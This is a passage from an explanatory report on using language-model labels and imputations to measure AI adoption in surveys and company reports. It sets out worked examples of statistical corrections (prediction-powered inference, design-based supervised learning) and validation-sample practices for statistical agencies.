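Jiang and colleagues' own study, from September 2026, tested whether a model can preserve such relationships. They used the 2022 China Family Panel Studies, a large household survey, and had AI estimate four facts about each worker from other information in the survey. The facts were computer use, foreign-language use, weekly hours and management responsibilities. The survey had asked about all four, so the researchers could compare the estimates with real answers. They split each worker's estimate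 into two parts:

worker's value = average for the occupation + worker's difference from that average

The first part can show whether people in occupations with long hours are less satisfied with their jobs, and the second can show whether people who work longer than others in the same occupation are less satisfied. Both were true in the real answers, and the AI estimates of weekly hours reproduced both results. A single score for each occupation, such as an AI exposure score, can't reproduce the second result because it gives everyone in the occupation the same value.

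The method did worse when the model knew only a worker's occupation and basic demographics, and when several related facts were missing at once. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it can fill in a few missing facts in a detailed survey but can't replace asking people.

Jiang and colleagues didn't test their method on AI use, which looks like a hard case. Bick and colleagues found that in most tasks fewer than half of the workers use AI, so occupation and tasks leave a lot unexplained. A worker's use of AI for other tasks is one of the better predictors. They estimate that a 10-point rise in that use goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points in the chance of using AI for a given task. But a survey that never asked about AI lacks all of those answers together, and Jiang and colleagues' method was weaker in that situation.

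Filled-in answers can also distort an estimated effect in the same ways as the labelling errors in company reports, even if the adoption rate is right. Suppose that AI users earn 10 percent more than other workers, but half of all workers skipped the question about AI. If a language model fills in the right share of users but picks them at random, the measured pay gap falls to about 5 percent. If it picks well-paid workers as the users, the measured gap will be too large.

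## Correcting estimates that rest on AI labels

Researchers can correct for many labelling errors without a better model. They have people label a random sample of the cases (a validation sample) independently of the AI, then use the differences between the two sets of labels to adjust the estimate. A few hundred human labels can be enough for a national adoption rate. Comparisons between groups need more, and a badly chosen sample or badly collected labels can make the correction useless.

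### Why high accuracy isn't enough

Even an accurate AI system gives a biased adoption rate if its false positives and false negatives don't cancel, and labelling more firms with it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and the estimate from AI labels is 22 percent. With 400 AI-labelled firms, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 26 percent, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 firms, the interval narrows to 21.2 to 22.8 percent and excludes it.

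*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression that used labels with 90 percent accuracy. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. In one of its tests on real labelling tasks, a language model classified 77.6 percent of texts correctly, but its estimate of the share that contained misinformation was off by 9 percentage points.

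### Leakage and validation samples

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out what researchers need for two uses of AI. In a prediction problem, the AI forecasts an outcome from a text, such as a company's share price from a news headline. In an estimation problem, the AI measures something a careful reader could find in the text, such as whether an annual report describes AI use, and the researcher uses these labels to calculate a share or run a regression.

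Prediction requires that there be no training leakage, which happens when the AI has already seen the test data during training and so looks better than it would on new data. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It still completed 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's date. This copied text is much better evidence of leakage than GPT-4o's 91.2 percent accuracy at predicting whether bills would pass the House. Only 7.4 percent passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6 percent of the time.

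Some overlap with the training data is harmless. The bias arises when the texts in the researcher's sample are more likely to have been in the training data than the other texts the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and the AI does better on texts it has seen. A researcher can avoid this by using a model whose weights were public before anyone wrote the texts, or by using confidential documents that never reached the internet, which should include survey answers held by a statistical agency. Drawing a random sample from a fixed collection also avoids the bias, but only for conclusions about that collection, so it doesn't show how well the AI will do on next year's reports.

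Random sampling deals with leakage in estimation problems too, but it doesn't correct labelling errors. Ludwig and colleagues prove that uncorrected AI labels are safe to use for every possible question only if they match the careful human measurement in every case. Small errors limit the bias but don't remove it, because they can still be related to the outcome.

They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts. The estimated link between the labels and share returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the model and prompt. A researcher with a validation sample can correct the estimates from every model and prompt towards the same target, which leaves less room to pick a favourable result.

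A correction needs a measurement that the researcher trusts and would use throughout if it were affordable. For time saved, that could come from a trial that times people. It is less clear what would count as the true value of a broad AI exposure score. A researcher could define exposure as the score a particular model gives, but Ludwig and colleagues object that each new model would then change the definition.

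### Correcting an adoption rate

In an illustrative case, AI labels 22 percent of 10,000 firms as adopters. People then label a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 firms without seeing the AI's answers.

| 400 checked firms | AI says yes | AI says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say yes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| People say no | 16 | 304 | 320 |
| Total | 88 | 312 | 400 |

The 16 false positives are 4 percent of the sample and the 8 false negatives are 2 percent. The AI's sensitivity is 72/80, or 90 percent, and its specificity is 304/320, or 95 percent.

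The oldest correction solves the observed-share formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20, or 20 percent. The method assumes that the sensitivity and specificity found in the sample hold for all 10,000 firms. The estimate also becomes very imprecise if the AI is only a little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

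Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions, simply subtracts the average error:

corrected share = AI's share for all firms − (false positives − false negatives) / firms checked

This is 22% − (16 − 8)/400, which again gives 20 percent. For the standard error, each false positive counts as +1, each false negative as −1 and each correct label as 0. The variance of these errors is 0.0596, and the variance of the AI's yes-or-no labels is 0.1716, so

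standard error = √(0.0596/400 + 0.1716/10,000) = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points. An office would need about 960 human labels to reach 1.3 points without the AI.

| Method | Adoption rate of firms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, uncorrected | 22% | 0.4 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Observed-share formula, solved for the true share | 20% | 1.5 points |
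| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 1.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest standard error and is the only wrong one.

Prediction-powered inference in this form assumes that the checked firms and the rest come from the same population, and that nobody used the 400 labels to build or tune the AI. An office that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest errors on those firms will be choosing partly by luck, so it should choose the prompt using a separate set of checked firms. The method assumes nothing about how the AI works or how accurate it is. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that for an average it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already use.

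The two corrections can give different results if an office keeps using an old validation sample. Suppose true adoption rises to 30 percent while the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The AI then labels 30.5 percent of firms as adopters. Subtracting the 2 points estimated from the old sample gives 28.5 percent, which is too low, but the formula still gives 30 percent. Either method works if the office uses a new validation sample each time.

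AI labels don't always make the estimate more precise. At 20 percent adoption, plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than using the 400 human labels alone, as long as the AI mislabels fewer than about 15 percent of firms. At 2 percent adoption, that limit would be about 2 percent. The same AI, with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, would then give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 from the human labels alone.

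*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the AI labels:

corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (AI's share for all firms − AI's share in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the AI labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.76, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points.

### Correcting a regression

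Subtracting the error also works for a regression with the AI label as the outcome. Ludwig and colleagues run the regression on the AI labels, run it again on the errors in the validation sample, and subtract the second result from the first.

In the earlier example of growing and shrinking firms, 20 percent of each group used AI, but the system reported 20.6 percent for growing firms and 17.6 percent for shrinking ones. The average errors are therefore +0.6 and −2.4 points, a difference of 3 points. Subtracting that difference from the measured gap of 3 points gives the correct gap of zero.

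The office would have to estimate that difference from a sample, and a sample large enough for a national rate can easily be too small for comparing two groups. With 5,000 firms in each group and 200 checked in each, the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is better than the 4.0 points from human labels alone, but still too imprecise to distinguish a true gap of 3 points from no gap.

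Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning is more flexible because people don't have to check every kind of case at the same rate. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher sets the probability that people will check each case. It can be higher for difficult cases, but it must be known and above zero for every case.
2. The researcher splits the cases into groups. For each group, a statistical model learns to predict the human label from the AI label and other information, using only checked cases from the other groups.
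3. Each case gets an adjusted value. An unchecked case keeps its prediction. For a checked case, the value is prediction + (human label − prediction) / checking probability.
4. The researcher runs the regression on the adjusted values.

Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for each of 1,000 firms, but only 700 use AI. People check one firm in 25, 40 in all, and find 28 users and 12 non-users. The adjusted values add up to 800 + 25 × (28 × 0.2 − 12 × 0.8), which is 700. The total is right even though a single value can look absurd, such as the −19.2 for a checked non-user.

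Dividing by the checking probability makes each checked case stand in for similar cases that nobody checked, which is why no probability can be zero. The method requires all the cases to be available at the start and assumes that the human labels are right. Accurate AI labels and a good prediction model make the result more precise, but neither is required.

It also applies only when the AI label is the outcome. Many studies of AI adoption instead use the label to explain profits or employment. Ludwig and colleagues cover that more complicated case in an appendix.

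In tests, these methods removed nearly all the bias, but the amount of precision the AI labels added varied. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills and used the human labels for only 250 bills in each. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and they were more precise than estimates from the human labels alone for every combination of model, prompt and question. Results were similar with 125 human labels. On the misinformation task, Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels to cut the 9-point bias to almost nothing. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone.

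Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, got a less encouraging result with newer models. They measured whether Republican members of Congress wrote more uncivil tweets than Democrats. Republicans wrote slightly fewer according to human labels, but more according to the labels from all ten combinations of model and prompt, and eight of those ten results were statistically significant. Design-based supervised learning brought every estimate to within about 2 points of the human result.

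Correcting the estimates made them less precise. When people had labelled 10 percent of the tweets, those labels alone gave a confidence interval 25 points wide. Adding the best model's labels widened it to 30 points, and adding the worst model's widened it to 46. Combining three models brought it back to about 25, so the AI labels still didn't improve precision. A bill's topic is probably much easier to recognise than incivility, which would explain why AI helped in one study and not in the other. Judging from an annual report whether a company really uses AI may well be closer in difficulty to recognising incivility.

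### When people check only the hard cases

Agencies often have people review the cases the AI is unsure about. This review improves those labels, but it can't be used to correct the rest. Suppose the AI in the example is unsure about 1,000 of the 10,000 firms.

| | Unsure | Confident | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| False positives | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| False negatives | 150 | 50 | 200 |
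| Effect on the number of adopters | 0 | +200 | +200 |

An office that checked only the cases the AI was unsure about would find that the AI got 30 percent of them wrong but that the errors cancelled out, so it would leave the estimate at 22 percent. All the bias comes from the confident labels, which the office would not have checked. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that checking only the most recent or the easiest documents makes the correction unreliable in the same way. The office can check difficult cases more often if it also checks some of the others and knows each case's probability of being checked.

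### When coders see the AI's suggestion

If the coders who check a validation sample accept the AI's suggestions too readily, they will miss some of its mistakes, and the AI will look more accurate than it is. If coders in the example accepted half of the AI's wrong labels, the office would find 2 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives. It would subtract 1 point instead of 2 and publish 21 percent. The standard error would fall from 1.3 points to 1.0, even though the estimate would be worse.

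Survey researchers knew about this problem before language models existed. When one coder reviews another's decision instead of coding the answer afresh, they call it dependent verification. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, applied the idea to AI by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers wrote all the suggestions, both right and wrong, but told participants that AI had produced them.

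| Mistake in the suggestion | Share of reviewers' answers that caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The last row is the most worrying for occupation and industry coding, where many mistakes involve a plausible code that doesn't fit the official definition. People who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

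Participants rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, when they had to type in the correct figure after each rejection. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it. All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes they would have made without suggestions.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included people who worked without AI. Their 410 annotators produced over 7,000 labels on tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Language models scored significantly higher when graded against the labels made with AI suggestions.

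Both experiments used online workers. Trained clerks may be more careful, but they also code thousands of answers under time pressure. The simplest protection is to hide the AI's suggestion from anyone labelling a validation sample.

### When the human labels are wrong

A correction moves the estimate towards what people would have found if they had labelled every case, so if they misread the reports, the corrected figure will be wrong too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets that found errors in at least 3.3 percent of labels on average. If human errors of that size all went in one direction, they would shift the estimate by more than the 2-point correction in the example.

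Having two people label each case independently reveals some of these errors. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used German survey answers that two researchers had coded separately, with a more senior expert settling disagreements. Using a second coder doubles most of the cost and misses mistakes that both coders make.

Jiang and colleagues instead treat the survey answer and the AI's estimate as two imperfect measures of the same thing. Under their assumptions, the measure that better explains the outcome is closer to the truth. The main assumption is that a measure's errors are unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome, which rules out the most troublesome kind of error. If a model estimates AI use partly from a worker's pay, its estimates will explain pay very well and could look more accurate than an honest survey answer.

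### When the errors change

A validation sample measures the errors of one AI system at one time. Suppose the office replaces its AI with a newer one that makes 2 percent false positives and 2 percent false negatives. The estimate from the new labels is correct at 20 percent, but applying the old 2-point correction would lower it to 18. The errors can also change while the model stays the same.

The safest course is to draw a new validation sample for every published figure. For a series published often, an office could check 100 firms each quarter and pool the last four quarters, as long as the model stayed the same and the error rates weren't clearly changing. The pooled sample would be slow to reflect a sudden change in error rates, so a new model should always get its own full sample.

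### What agencies must do and what researchers propose

Some controls are documented requirements. Beckhusen and colleagues, for example, describe the Census Bureau's 6 percent limit on its clerks' errors. But limiting the number of errors doesn't limit bias, because clerks could wrongly assign most of that 6 percent to the same few occupations.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) in U.S. Federal Government* (Rawal, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader federal rules on AI as they stood in January 2025. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found inaccurate and incomplete entries. Even a complete inventory may not help anyone correct a statistic. The Labor Department's inventory, for example, lists its autocoders but not their accuracy.

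A later memo from the White House budget office, M-24-10, required risk assessments, continuing monitoring and public notice for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Software that assigns occupation codes may not have fallen under these rules.

The measures proposed below go further. Some come from researchers and others follow from the cases above, and their costs vary widely.

**Running old and new coders in parallel.** Before switching, an agency would code the same answers with both the old and new coders and publish the difference for each occupation. In the earlier example, a new coder made an occupation appear to grow from 2.75 to 2.92 percent of workers. If the two coders' errors are independent, a random sample of 10,000 answers would measure that 0.17-point change with a standard error of about 0.08 points, just enough to detect it. At the Census Bureau, the old method sent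 72 percent of cases to clerks and the new one sends 48 percent, so clerks would have to code at least another 2,400 of those answers to reproduce the old method. That is little extra work compared with the 500,000 cases a year that the new model saves.

**Fixing the model version.** Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to report the exact version, settings, full prompt and date of use. An agency can keep using the same version of a model if it downloads it, and the Census Bureau's autocoder is built on a downloaded model. Von der Heyde and colleagues add that running a model locally keeps survey answers private. Local models may be less accurate, though. The only model that performed well enough in their study was a commercial one, GPT-4o, which they had trained further on human codes. They didn't train the two downloadable models this way, so the comparison may understate how accurate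 those models can be.

**Publishing error rates by category.** Von der Heyde and colleagues had language models sort people's reasons for answering surveys into 22 categories. Without further training, the models were much better at some categories than others, which changed how common each reason appeared to be. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this. But publishing an error rate for every category can require checking many cases. Measuring an error rate of 6 percent to within 2 points takes about 540 checked cases, so doing it for all 570 of the Census Bureau's occupation codes would take more than 300,000. Checking that many would use up most of the clerical work saved. Error rates for 25 broad groups would take about 13,500 cases, and the agency could add rates for the occupations that researchers who study AI examine most.

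**Keeping some measurement free of AI.** The BTOS already calculates its headline rate without AI, from the boxes that respondents tick. For occupations, an agency could publish a yearly estimate based only on answers that people coded without seeing AI suggestions. With 10,000 answers, the estimate for an occupation with 3 percent of workers would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is too wide to detect most yearly changes, but narrow enough to reveal a large error in the main series.

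An agency that can afford only one of these should probably choose the random sample that people code blind. It could use the same 10,000 answers to correct the main estimates, calculate error rates for broad groups and measure most of the break when the software changes.
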